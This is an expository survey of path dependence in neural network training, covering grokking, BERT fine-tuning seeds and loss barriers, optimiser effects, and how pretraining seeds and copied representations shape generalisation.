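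Networks with fixed attention and those with ordinary attention both produced the disc. So did a Clock network that Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded from Zhong's group, with two dimensions accounting for more than 99% of its variation. They conclude that the Clock as first described, with attention already adding the angles, does not arise naturally. The torus appeared in a different architecture, which receives the two embeddings side by side. Because the disc is a projection of the torus, they regard even these networks as doing the same calculation by another route.

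In the paper's own tests, however, the distributions of φ and ψ still differ slightly but significantly between the two kinds of attention. The difference is much larger on one of the measures that Zhong's group had used to tell the methods apart, and a few neurons in the ordinary-attention networks contain the multiplied term that the Clock requires. Whether these networks share an algorithm therefore depends on how detailed the definition of an algorithm is. At a more abstract level, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes both as approximate versions of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders.

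The dispute matters less for behaviour than the difference between the sorting solutions did, because both kinds of network can give the correct answer for every possible input.

### The same algorithm in more or fewer neurons

Sager and colleagues asked whether the solution depends on the learning rule, meaning the optimiser together with the method that calculates each neuron's learning signal. Every rule that led to grokking produced the Fourier algorithm, and none produced the Pizza algorithm, according to the test that Zhong's group proposed. The networks differed in how many neurons implemented the algorithm.

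To measure this, the researchers took the norm aⱼ of the outgoing weights of each of the n neurons in a layer and calculated

(Σⱼ aⱼ)² / (n Σⱼ aⱼ²).

For four neurons with norms of 1, 1, 0 and 0, this measure gives 4/(4 × 2), or 50%. The standard networks, trained with Adam, used 60% of their 256 neurons. When the researchers rescaled the gradients so that every neuron received a learning signal of the same size, the figure rose to 99% and test accuracy fell by about two percentage points. Seven other optimisers gave between 47% and 61%, so networks can use less than 60% of their neurons.

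A neuron falls out of use when its learning signal is too weak to counteract weight decay. In a simplified model, ordinary training makes each neuron grow in proportion to its current size, so initial differences persist. If the neurons receive equal learning signals instead, those differences fade. In the real networks, the share of neurons in use varied little between seeds. The disuse was also reversible, because when the researchers switched to equal signals in a network that had already grokked, the share in use rose from 60% to above 95% within 300 passes.

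The number of neurons in use had a clear effect on later training. The researchers fine-tuned networks that had learned addition on a new operation and counted the passes needed to reach 90% test accuracy:

| Start | Subtraction | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 1,410 | 1,200 |
| Addition network using 60% of neurons | 640 | 1,800 |
| Addition network using 99% of neurons | 1,540 | 1,940 |

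Unused neurons, which fine-tuning could adapt to the new task, accounted for about two thirds of the difference between the two addition networks on subtraction. Multiplication uses different frequencies from addition, and both addition networks were worse starting points for it than random weights. Two networks with the same algorithm and similar accuracy can therefore differ in how quickly they learn a new task.

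### Starting from another model's embeddings

If much of the delay comes from the time it takes to learn good features, then copying them from a trained network should shorten it. Jia (2026), in *Beyond Embedding Transfer*, tested this by moving parts of a transformer that had grokked a + b into a new one that had to learn 2a + b, with p = 113. Each condition had 12 runs of up to 30,000 steps. The averages below count unfinished runs as 30,000:

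| Parts copied | Runs reaching 90% accuracy | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 of 12 | 27,950 |
| Internal layers | 0 of 12 | 30,000 |
| Embeddings | 12 of 12 | 4,221 |
| Output layer | 12 of 12 | 2,596 |
| All three | 12 of 12 | 1,058 |

Jia found that copying the embeddings nearly eliminated the delay before generalisation, and that copying only the output layer helped even more. Copying only the internal layers did not help, but copying them with the other parts sped up learning. Even including the roughly 5,700 steps it took to train the original network, the whole process was about four times faster than training from scratch.

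The scale of the copied weights mattered too. For the results in the table, Jia rescaled them to the norm of fresh random weights. When the embeddings kept their original norm, the average rose from 4,221 steps to 18,033. The transferred solution could also be unstable. As one-layer networks continued to train at the full learning rate, their accuracy fell by an average of 22 points before recovering to 99.8%.

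### How long image classifiers keep a trace of the start

Das and colleagues studied image classifiers in settings where little or nothing removes the influence of the starting point. Their main experiment covered 25 initial scales, five optimisers and five batch sizes, with ten seeds for each combination, for a total of 6,250 runs. For each optimiser and batch size, they averaged test accuracy over the seeds and measured the gap in average accuracy between the best and worst initial scales. A gap of zero means the initial scale does not affect average accuracy.

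Further tests with plain SGD show which changes closed the gap that it leaves at a low learning rate:

| Learning rate | Weight decay | Gap, batches of 16 | Gap, batches of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | none | 22.8 | 26.5 |
| 0.01 | none | 9.7 | 23.8 |
| 0.1 | none | 4.5 | 8.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Larger learning rates helped, especially with small batches, whose gradients are noisier. Das and colleagues estimate that this noise erases the influence of the starting point at a rate that depends on the square of the learning rate divided by the batch size. At a learning rate of 0.001 the effect is tiny, which would explain why thousands of extra passes did not help.

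Weight decay acts faster. With batches of 128 and a learning rate of 0.01, a decay of 0.001 left a gap of 17.4 points, while a decay of 0.005 brought the gap below one point. The total strength of the decay (its rate times the sum of the step sizes) was about 0.94 in the first case and 4.7 in the second. If a weight received no other updates, these totals would leave about 39% and 1% of its initial value. Adam closed most of the gap without weight decay, probably because it uses a separate step size for each weight, which disturbs quantities that small steps of ordinary gradient descent would preserve.

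Extra training helps during the long plateau in modular addition because weight decay keeps changing the network after it has fitted the data. The image classifiers trained with slow SGD had also fitted their data, but almost nothing was left to move them away from the solution near their starting point.

### What the starting weights determine

In modular addition, the scale of the initial weights affects when a network generalises much more than the random seed does. Kataria repeated ten configurations with five seeds each, and the time to generalisation typically varied by about 8%. The variation reached 18% in a configuration where grokking was barely possible.

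The final algorithm seems to depend much less on the starting point. Salah and Yevick found that the embedding values always ended up in two clusters, around +0.4 and −0.4, whatever the scale of the initial weights. This is only a coarse check, because one cannot tell from a list of values which frequencies a network uses. Sager and colleagues ran more detailed tests and found the Fourier algorithm in every seed. However, test accuracy was much lower when Salah and Yevick drew all the initial weights from between 1.6 and 2.

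The seed does affect the details of the solution. Sager and colleagues compared networks that were trained on the same data and differed only in their initial weights. The networks gave nearly all the same answers, but their output scores had a correlation of only 0.45. Earlier work on related tasks found that the learned components varied from run to run, so the initial weights probably affect which frequencies a network uses.

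In grokking, the algorithm a network finally learns therefore shows low path dependence, at least when weight decay is strong enough. A researcher who examined one of these networks during the plateau would correctly conclude that it had memorised its training data, but would be wrong to expect the finished network to rely on memorisation too.

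## Text classifiers with equal scores and different rules

An early experiment showed that repeated fine-tuning runs of the text model BERT can produce models that differ greatly on unfamiliar inputs. This happened even though the runs started from weights that already encoded a lot about language, unlike the sorting and modular-addition networks, which started from random weights.

### One hundred copies of BERT

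McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. The model has to judge whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. For instance, "You outwitted me" contradicts "You have never outwitted me". All runs used the same pretrained weights and data, and differed only in the initial weights of the new classifier head and the order of the examples.

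On ordinary test examples, all 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, any two copies gave the same label 93.1% of the time. Of the 9,815 examples, every copy got the same 6,526 right and the same 526 wrong.

The researchers then used HANS, a test designed to catch models that rely on shortcuts. One such shortcut is to assume that a sentence entails any other sentence made from its words. HANS includes pairs such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", where this rule gives the wrong answer. HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, so guessing would be right half the time. A model that always followed the word-overlap rule would score zero on these misleading pairs:

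| Type of misleading pair | Worst copy | Average | Best copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Prepositional phrase | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Relative clause | 9% | 33% | 67% |
| Conjunction | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| Passive | 0% | 1% | 4% |

The seed strongly affected scores on four of the five types, but nearly every copy failed on passives, for example by inferring "The senators helped the managers" from "The senators were helped by the managers". Overall scores across the five types ranged from 5% to 55%, so even the best copy did little better than guessing. The copies differed in how strongly they relied on word overlap, and none had mastered the grammar.

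McCoy and colleagues suggested that the loss surface has many local minima, points where the loss is lower than anywhere nearby, and that training is about equally likely to reach any of them. The initial head and the order of examples would then decide which one a run reaches. They did not examine the loss surface to check this.

### Measuring the barrier between two models

One way to check is to mix the weights of two trained models. If θ_A and θ_B are the weights of models A and B, then αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B gives a model in which each weight is a weighted average of the two originals. Changing α from 1 to 0 moves along the straight line from A to B. The loss barrier measures how far the loss L on this line rises above the weighted average of the losses at its ends:

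barrier = max over α of [L(αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B) − αL(θ_A) − (1 − α)L(θ_B)].

The following losses are made up:

| Share of A (α) | Loss of the mixed model | Weighted average of the end losses | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0 |

The barrier is the largest difference, 0.20. Two models with a barrier close to zero between them have linear mode connectivity, and researchers usually treat them as part of the same basin.

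### Clusters that follow different rules

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, measured the barriers between the 100 MNLI models. They also fine-tuned BERT 100 times to recognise duplicate questions from Quora and 48 times to judge whether English sentences are grammatical. For each pair of models, they calculated the loss at intervals of a tenth along the line between them, using 512 ordinary examples of the task.

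From these losses they computed the convexity gap, the largest barrier between any two points on the line, including points in the middle. They treated this gap as a distance and applied spectral clustering, which groups items separated by small distances. The procedure did not use the HANS scores, so any match between the clusters and those scores would be a real finding.

The MNLI models formed one cluster of 88 and another of 12:

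| Average accuracy | Cluster of 88 | Cluster of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MNLI examples | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| Misleading word-overlap pairs | 30.1% | 9.6% |

The models in the small cluster seemed to treat a sentence as an unordered set of words. The best of them scored only about 16% on the misleading word-overlap pairs. The models in the large cluster were more sensitive to sentence structure, but they tended to rely on a different shortcut, assuming that a sentence entails any complete clause inside it. This leads to mistakes such as inferring "The artist slept" from "If the artist slept, the actor ran". Models that avoided this mistake tended to be in the small cluster.

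Dividing these models by word-overlap score only partly matches dividing them by connectivity, although *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) calls the two "essentially equivalent". The averages and spreads that Juneja and colleagues report imply that cluster membership accounts for about 29% of the variance in the scores, and most of the remaining variance is within the large cluster. A model's position relative to the two cluster centres predicted its score better, with an absolute correlation of at least 0.65. Models in the large cluster that were near the boundary behaved a little more like those in the small cluster.

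The evidence from the other two tasks is weaker. The Quora models also formed two clusters, but these differed only slightly on questions with rearranged words, scoring 0.436 and 0.424 on F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. The gap on ordinary questions (0.879 against 0.872) was larger relative to the spread within each cluster, so the clusters may partly reflect how good the models are overall. In the grammar task, one model stood apart from the other 47. It did best on sentences from unfamiliar sources, but one model is too few to establish a pattern.

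### Why one basin was expected

These clusters surprised researchers, who had expected models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint (a saved set of weights) to share a basin. In 2020, Behnam Neyshabur and colleagues had found that image models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights were linearly connected, while models trained from the same random weights had barriers between them. Pretraining therefore seemed to determine the basin before fine-tuning began. Model souping, which averages the weights of several fine-tuned models, depends on the models sharing a basin, and it had worked better for images than for text.

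Juneja and colleagues suggest that image classifiers can work using just local textures and curves, while the meaning of a sentence depends on its overall structure. This might allow text classifiers to learn more distinct rules, but the researchers did not test the idea.

The study tested whether models in the smaller cluster simply needed more training. As fine-tuning on the Quora questions continued, some models near the boundary drifted towards the larger cluster. Models near the middle of either cluster moved closer to its centre, so more training made them less likely to switch. This path dependence suggests that researchers could predict some models' final rule from an early checkpoint.

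The new classifier head was probably an important source of the separation. When Juneja and colleagues trained the head alone before fine-tuning the whole model, as Kumar and colleagues had recommended, the gaps between models shrank and the strong clustering disappeared. However, the word-overlap scores changed only slightly, so much of the variation in behaviour can remain even when the barriers largely vanish.

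### Barriers between networks that agree

Two models with a barrier between them can still behave identically, because different weights can compute the same function. One example is a network with one input x and two hidden neurons. Each neuron multiplies x by its own weight and outputs the result, or zero if the result is negative, and the network adds the two outputs. With weights of 1 and −1, the network computes |x|. Swapping the neurons gives weights of −1 and 1 and the same function. Halfway between these two networks, both weights are zero, so the output is always zero. If the targets are |x| and the training inputs are 1 and −1, the loss ½(f − y)², where f is the output and y is the target, is 0 at both ends and 0.5 in the middle, so the barrier is 0.5.

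A symmetry is a way to rearrange a network's weights without changing its function. Symmetries probably explain many of the barriers that Konda (2026) found in *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*. Konda trained 50 small transformers from different seeds to classify elliptic curves, a family of equations in number theory, by whether their rank was 0 or 1. The rank is the number of independent rational solutions of a certain kind. Konda defined the barrier between two networks as one minus the lowest accuracy on the straight line between their weights. All 1,225 pairs had a barrier, ranging from 0.18 to 0.89 with a mean of 0.556. On average, then, the worst model on the line was right about 44% of the time, which is below chance. Yet the original networks agreed on 99.2% of test curves on average, and every pair agreed on at least 98.8%.

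Part of this agreement follows from high accuracy. The networks were right about 99.1% of the time, and two networks this accurate must agree on at least 98.2% of two-way choices. But the networks also shared many of their errors, since they disagreed on only 0.8% of the curves and independent errors would have led to disagreement on about 1.8%. All 50 also gave more attention to inputs at prime-numbered positions, which carry the essential information about a curve, so it is more likely that they had learned similar methods. Still, the agreement figures come from curves sampled the same way as the training data, and the BERT copies also agreed on most ordinary examples.

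Symmetries are a less likely explanation for the barriers between BERT models. Konda's networks started from different random weights, so similar neurons could easily end up in different positions, but the BERT copies all started with the same neurons in the same order. When Juneja and colleagues ran a matching algorithm on the BERT copies, it did not reorder any neurons.

Experiments with smaller changes to the starting point support this view. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, copied a network, slightly changed the copy's weights, and trained both on identical batches in the same order. In image networks trained from random weights, changing a single weight at the start was enough to cause a barrier between the finished networks. The same change had much less effect after the first 0.5% of training. Reordering neurons did not lower the barriers, and networks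 with larger barriers tended to have less similar internal features. The researchers conclude that the networks had probably learned different functions, although a better matching method might reduce the barriers.

### Removing barriers by matching neurons

Transformers have other symmetries besides the order of their neurons. For example, someone can rotate the vectors that pass between layers and adjust the surrounding weights to cancel the rotation. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, used these symmetries to align models trained from different random weights. Their most effective method repeatedly adjusts the alignment of one model to lower the loss of mixtures near the midpoint. The alignment changes neither model's function. They measured these loss barriers between image transformers trained on CIFAR-10 and between small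 language models of the GPT-2 type:

| Alignment | Image transformers | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 4.35 |
| By similar activations | 1.27 | 4.04 |
| By similar weights | 0.36 | 1.57 |
| Learned, with reordering only | 0.45 | 1.58 |
| Learned, with rotations too | 0.00 | 0.41 |

Most of the original barrier came from how the models arranged their weights, but reordering alone left a substantial part of it. This limits the conclusions from the BERT and *Butterfly Effect* experiments, because their matching tests considered only reorderings.

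Alignment has not removed every barrier, though. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) tried many ways of matching the attention heads of transformers whose weights all started from different random values. This produced linear connections on small datasets, but never on larger ones such as ImageNet and WikiText-103. *BUMP* (Kiss, Muntag and colleagues, 2026) reports that narrow image networks also keep large barriers after neuron matching. In these cases, the networks may have learned different functions, or the search may have missed a suitable alignment.

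### Connected models that behave differently

Two models with no barrier between them can still behave differently. In the cow example, the solutions (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) have no barrier between them, because the weights of every mixture also add up to 1. But on a photograph of a cow on a beach, the two models output 0.8 and −0.8. No two solutions of a linear model with squared loss have a barrier between them, however differently they treat unfamiliar inputs.

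*Altair-Nidhogg* (2026) compares two models fine-tuned from the same released weights on the same data, but with different seeds. The accuracy barrier between them was only 0.7 percentage points, yet they disagreed on 8.3% of their decisions. The model halfway between them disagreed with each on between 4% and 5% of decisions, so behaviour seemed to change gradually along the line.

Barriers are therefore useful for finding groups of models that may follow different rules, as they were with BERT. Researchers still have to test each group on inputs where the rules give different answers.

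### Solutions that depend on the optimiser

Two runs on the same data can also learn different solutions if they use different optimisers. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared AdamW with Muon, a newer optimiser that spreads each update more evenly over the directions in a weight matrix. With weight decay, AdamW tends to limit the size of the largest individual weight, while Muon limits how much a weight matrix can stretch any input vector.

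On a dataset constructed for a network with two hidden neurons, these limits lead to different solutions. Two solutions that satisfy the same optimiser's limit can be joined by a path of zero loss, after reordering the neurons if necessary. But every path from an AdamW solution to a Muon solution, even a curved one, reaches a loss of at least ½. This is a stronger separation than an ordinary loss barrier, which concerns only the straight line between two solutions.

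The separation did not appear when they trained GPT-2-style models with about 30 to 50 million weights. They aligned pairs of models, then looked for a path between them made of two straight segments, choosing the bend to keep the loss low. In one AdamW–Muon pair, the models had losses of 3.51 and 3.48, and no model sampled along the path had a loss above 3.55.

The two optimisers still produced measurably different solutions, with almost no barrier between them. The researchers calculated the stable rank of one weight matrix, which measures roughly how many directions carry most of the matrix's strength. It rose steadily along the path from the AdamW model, where it was 60.6, to the Muon model, where it was 139.9. Mixtures of such models also did slightly better on text from another dataset than the weighted average of the two original models' losses would suggest.

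### Does stopping pretraining early cause path dependence?

*Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM supervised fine-tuning*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, used the BERT results to predict that fine-tuning large language models (LLMs) would be path-dependent. It argued that linearly connected models generalise in similar ways, so fine-tuning is roughly path-independent if its runs always end up connected. Fine-tuned BERT models are often disconnected, while RoBERTa and T5, two text models with much longer pretraining, seemed to give connected ones. Pretraining for LLMs of the time usually went through the data only once and stopped far from convergence, the point at which further training brings little improvement, so those LLMs should resemble BERT.

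The author also suggested a mechanism. Long pretraining might make one set of features clearly the most useful for a new task, so every fine-tuning run would use it. With less pretraining, several sets might be about equally useful, and the choice between them would depend on chance. The author wrote the post in about two hours and described the argument as speculative and testable by experiment.

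The comparison with RoBERTa is weaker than the post implies. Juneja and colleagues found no clear clusters among fine-tuned RoBERTa models, which also did better than BERT models on pairs with misleading word overlap. But the barriers between RoBERTa models were about as large as those between BERT models. RoBERTa also differs from BERT in its training objective and settings, so longer pretraining may not be the cause of either difference.

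In *Exploring Mode Connectivity for Pre-trained Language Models*, Qin, Qian and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned pairs of T5 models on MNLI and on a reading task. The pairs were well connected whether the researchers changed the order of the data or added different random noise to the initial weights. But when they froze T5 and trained only adapters with different initial weights, performance dropped sharply along the straight line between the two solutions, although a curved path still connected them. The pretrained model was the same in both experiments, so the amount of pretraining cannot be the only thing that affects how well two solutions are connected.

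Kwok and colleagues later tested the effect of pretraining more directly. They used BERT checkpoints from 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pretraining (the last is about 100 passes through the data). From each checkpoint, they fine-tuned two almost identical copies and measured the barrier between the resulting models. On two of the five tasks, the checkpoint with the most pretraining gave the largest barriers, the opposite of what the convergence argument implies. Longer pretraining also made fine-tuning less stable in some tests of OLMo, a more recent language model, on mathematics problems, but it made fine-tuning more stable for small image models.

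This is strong evidence against a general rule that more pretraining makes fine-tuned models more connected. It is weaker evidence about path dependence in behaviour, because the experiment measured barriers but not how the language models handled unfamiliar inputs. The researchers suggest that the longest-trained BERT was more fragile during fine-tuning because it had become too specialised to its pretraining data.

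Other results are mixed. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that accuracy on one language task had a standard deviation of about 4.3 percentage points across five seeds (a variance of 18.2), so the seed can matter even on ordinary test examples. By contrast, *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) mixed pairs of separately trained solutions that made a model reply in a chosen language. In each pair, one solution was trained on reference answers and the other was trained to imitate the effect of a written instruction. Along the line between them, the share of replies that followed the trained behaviour stayed at or above 86% in all 33 pairs. Moving the same distance in a random direction did not preserve the behaviour. These solutions were well connected, but they might still differ in ways the test did not measure.

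*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that the predictions of larger models pretrained with different seeds became more alike again late in pretraining, while those of smaller models did not. A large model whose training stops early may therefore be more consistent across seeds than one would expect from its distance from convergence.

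The post's conclusion may still be right for some LLMs, but its explanation has held up poorly. A better test would repeat the BERT experiment on several checkpoints of one LLM, fine-tuning many copies of each and comparing their answers on unfamiliar inputs. It would also need more than one pretraining run, since results that are consistent across copies of one checkpoint may not hold for a model pretrained with a different seed. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) combined seven pretraining seeds with fourteen fine-tuning seeds and found that the pretraining seed accounted for 89.9% of the variance in generalisation.

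## 278 pretraining runs given the same fine-tuning

In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Fuming Yang and Core Francisco Park pretrained 278 small transformers with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each one on the same new task. The models finished pretraining with similar losses, but after fine-tuning the best was seven times as accurate as the worst on unfamiliar inputs. The researchers also altered the models' internal features to test whether these caused the difference, a test that was not part of the BERT experiments.

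### A world of cities

The training data describe 5,175 cities, each with a fixed position on a flat map. The data identify each city by a string such as p_6400 and never give its coordinates. The model trains on statements such as dist(p_6400, p_8995)=728, which gives the distance between two cities. The seven kinds of statement, called tasks, include distance, angle and Manhattan distance (the east–west distance plus the north–south distance). A model that has learned where the cities lie can use the same map for every task.

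In the new fine-tuning task, the model gets four cities and has to write the signed angle between the line from the first to the second and the line from the third to the fourth. An answer within 10 degrees counts as correct. Yang and Park divided the cities into the Americas and the rest of the world, and all four cities in each fine-tuning example come from the same group. The OOD test mixes the groups, for example by asking for the angle between a line in the Americas and a line in Asia. Pretraining mixed them freely, so every model could have learned one map of the whole world.

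Random guessing scores 0.06 on this test, and always giving the most common angle scores 0.10. The researchers counted a run as generalising only if it scored above 0.205, slightly higher than the best score from any control model without a common map.

### Similar losses, different generalisation

The final pretraining losses all lay within 5% of one another. The best OOD accuracy that each run reached during fine-tuning ranged from 0.07 to 0.50:

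| OOD accuracy | Runs |
|---|---|
| 0.40 or more | 3 |
| 0.30 to 0.40 | 12 |
| 0.205 to 0.30 | 47 |
| 0.205 or less | 216 |

Most models that failed the OOD test had learned the task on familiar inputs. Median in-distribution accuracy was 0.89, and many runs that never generalised scored as well as those that did. Pretraining loss was also a weak predictor of generalisation, since the 27 runs with the lowest loss included only 2 of the 15 that generalised best.

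The differences arose well before pretraining ended. For 266 of the runs, the researchers also fine-tuned from an earlier checkpoint, where the loss first reached about 0.96. OOD accuracy still ranged from 0.08 to 0.45, and it correlated at 0.84 with the result from the fully pretrained model.

Earlier work on the same kind of world gave some reason to expect more agreement. In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, Park (2026) found that models trained on a single task arranged the cities very differently, while models trained on two or three tasks arranged them much more similarly. Even models with no tasks in common reached a similarity of about 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1. The 278 models were each trained on seven tasks, so models can evidently have a high average similarity and still differ in ways that matter for a new task.

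### Which random choices mattered

The 89.9% figure overstates the pretraining seed's share of the variance, because Yang and Park picked the seven pretrained models in that test to cover the full range of results. When they repeated the test with 43 randomly chosen models and ten fine-tuning seeds for each, the share was 73.6%, still far more than the share of about a quarter in the BERT experiment on pronouns.

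The fine-tuning seed mattered most for borderline models. One of them scored from 0.09 to 0.31 across seeds, while the best of the seven stayed between 0.34 and 0.45 and the two worst never exceeded 0.10.

A pretraining seed sets both the initial weights and the order of the data. To separate their effects, the researchers took ten seeds and combined each one's initial weights with every other's data order, for 90 more pretraining runs. A seed's original score predicted neither how its initial weights did with other data orders (a correlation of −0.12) nor how its data order did with other initial weights (0.02). Each combination was run only once, but the results suggest that no set of random initial weights was good in itself, and that what mattered was the weights pretraining produced from them.

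### Supplying the correct map

If the models failed because their maps were poor, a correct map should help. In a separate version of the experiment, the researchers turned each city's true coordinates into a vector and added it to the model's internal features for that city, during both pretraining and fine-tuning. As a control, they gave other models the coordinates of the wrong cities:

| Coordinates supplied | In-distribution accuracy | OOD accuracy |
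|---|---|---|
| None | 0.93 | 0.17 |
| Shuffled between cities | 0.87 | 0.17 |
| Correct | 0.97 | 0.90 |

The shuffled coordinates also gave every city a consistent label, so the gain must have come from the correct positions. A good map is therefore enough for good generalisation. But this doesn't show that the 278 ordinary runs differed because of their maps, since none of them came close to 0.90.

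### Copying one model's representation into another

A more direct test used the differences that had arisen naturally. The researchers took one of the three best models as a teacher and two poor models as recipients. They treated the vectors that a model produces after its fifth layer as its representation of the input. If h and h_T are these vectors in the recipient and the teacher, the extra loss is

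‖h − h_T‖²,

the squared distance between them. The recipient first trained with this loss on ordinary pretraining text, then kept it while fine-tuning on the new task. For comparison, other copies of the recipients learned to match the teacher's next-token probabilities instead:

| Treatment | Recipient A | Recipient B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Copy the teacher's outputs | 0.07 | 0.07 |
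| Copy its representation before fine-tuning only | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Copy its representation before and during fine-tuning | 0.28 | 0.27 |

Copying the outputs brought the models' predictions closer together, but the two already chose the same next token 81% of the time, so there was little left to copy. Yang and Park relate the failure to other research in which students picked up a teacher's traits from its outputs only when they shared its base model.

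Copying the representation only before fine-tuning changes just the starting point. Most of the benefit was gone by the end, with recipient A reaching 0.20 before falling back to 0.13. The full treatment also changes what fine-tuning optimises, because the extra loss keeps pulling the recipient towards the teacher. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that the representation affects generalisation, but weaker evidence that a better starting point would be enough.

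### Maps that fine-tuning did not join

The control models were pretrained on data in which no statement related a city in the Americas to one elsewhere. These models learned two separate maps, and little determined how one lay relative to the other. Rotating one map by 30 degrees leaves every angle within it unchanged, but makes an angle between a line on that map and a line on the other wrong by 30 degrees. None of the 30 fine-tuning runs from these models scored above 0.20.

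The researchers then fine-tuned such models on the missing statements, covering all seven tasks. The two maps became less sharply separated but did not merge, and none of the 25 fine-tuning runs passed the threshold. This looks like path dependence, since the same kind of data had often produced a shared map when it was present from the start. However, the 25 runs came from only five pretrained models. Among the 278 ordinary models, 22% passed the threshold, and at that rate five models would all fail about 28% of the time. The maps are therefore stronger evidence of path dependence than the number of failed runs.

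The maps joined when the model copied the representation of a teacher whose pretraining had mixed the groups. OOD accuracy rose from 0.08 to 0.32, even though the fine-tuning examples still never mixed the groups. Copying the teacher's outputs instead left accuracy at 0.08.

### Fine-tuning that limits how far features move

Models that generalised better tended to change less during fine-tuning. Across the runs, the total change in the weights had a correlation of −0.40 with OOD accuracy, and the difference was concentrated in the layers that build the representation. Yang and Park suspected that models with poor maps fitted the new examples by distorting those maps, while models with good maps could leave theirs mostly unchanged.

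To test this, they fine-tuned all 278 models again with a penalty for moving the representation away from its own recent values. Models with poor maps now did badly even on in-distribution inputs. In-distribution accuracy ranged from 0.10 to 0.86, and its correlation with OOD accuracy was 0.67, compared with 0.51 under ordinary fine-tuning. A developer could use in-distribution accuracy under the penalty as a check that needs no OOD data. It ranked a run that generalised above one that did not about 95% of the time.

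The penalty shows which models are poor but does not improve them. In a smaller test with a fixed target, it raised two of the better models to between 0.30 and 0.40 and left two poor ones near chance. When the penalty was too strong, even good models did worse.

Scores under the penalty also predicted which models made good teachers. When the researchers copied 274 models into the same poor recipient, the recipient's OOD accuracy correlated at 0.70 with the teacher's own score under the penalty. In a test with 29 teachers, ordinary fine-tuning scores did not predict the gains (correlation −0.21). A model can apparently have a useful representation that ordinary fine-tuning spoils.

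Nobody has identified what makes a representation good. Measures of its geometry correlated only weakly with OOD accuracy (at most 0.16). The best predictor was how well a simple linear readout could recover the answer to the new task before fine-tuning, but the top tenth of models on this measure included only 7 of the 15 best.

### Copying representations between language models

The researchers repeated the copying experiment with Pythia, a public family of language models. Two of its sizes, with 160 million and 410 million weights, each have ten versions pretrained with different seeds. The fine-tuning text described 400 invented people, the cities they lived in and the countries those cities were in. For 240 of them, it also included questions about which country they lived in. The OOD test used the same question for the other 160 people, so the model had to combine two facts it had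 learned separately.

After ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy ranged from 0.21 to 0.32 across the smaller models and from 0.30 to 0.54 across the larger ones. Copying a representation from a stronger model again helped the weaker ones:

| Recipient | Ordinary fine-tuning | Kept close to its own representation | Given a teacher's representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| 410M, first | 0.28 | 0.34–0.42 | 0.47–0.56 |
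| 410M, second | 0.37 | 0.31–0.37 | 0.48–0.55 |

These results are for layers near the output: layer 10 of 12 in the smaller model and layers 20 and 22 of 24 in the larger one. In the smaller model, copying the representation at layer 2 helped no more than keeping the model close to its own representation. An early attempt with the larger model, using shallower layers and a stronger pull, also failed, and the researchers chose the later settings in response. The effect is large and appeared with both teachers and both 410M recipients, but it depends on which layers are copied and how strongly.

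### When fine-tuning reuses or refines features

The equations that Anguita and colleagues derived show in more detail when fine-tuning keeps pretrained features and when it replaces them. Their simple network has one effective weight per feature,

β = v⁺w⁺ − v⁻w⁻,

where the w's are in the first layer and the v's in the second. The subtraction allows β to start at zero. If the first-layer weights start at w and the second-layer weights at v, two numbers describe the start of pretraining:

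c = w² + v² and λ = (w² − v²)/c.

The overall scale is c. The relative scale λ runs from −1, when the second layer has all the initial weight, to 1, when the first layer does. Suppose pretraining gives a feature an effective weight b, and the second layer is then reset to a small value γ. For that feature, define

m = 2c(1 + λ)(1 + √(1 + (b/c)²)) + γ².

Training finds the solution with the lowest total penalty among those that fit the fine-tuning data. An effective weight z adds a penalty of about z²/(2m) if it is much smaller than m, which favours spreading weight over many features. If z is much larger than m, the penalty grows roughly in proportion to the size of z, which favours using few features. A strong pretrained feature has a larger m, so using it adds a smaller penalty.

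The formula gives the following costs for a pretrained feature with b = 1 and a new feature with b = 0, taking γ = 0:

| Start of pretraining | Cost of the new feature relative to the pretrained one, at z = 1 | Cost increase when z doubles on the pretrained feature | Result of fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0.01, λ = 0.99 | 12.1 | 3.8 times | Reuses features with little refinement |
| c = 0.01, λ = −0.9 | 2.8 | 2.6 times | Reuses and refines features |
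| c = 0.01, λ = −0.9999 | 1.4 | 2.2 times | Picks few features, mostly regardless of pretraining |
| c = 100, λ = 0 | 1.0 | 4.0 times | Uses many features, regardless of pretraining |

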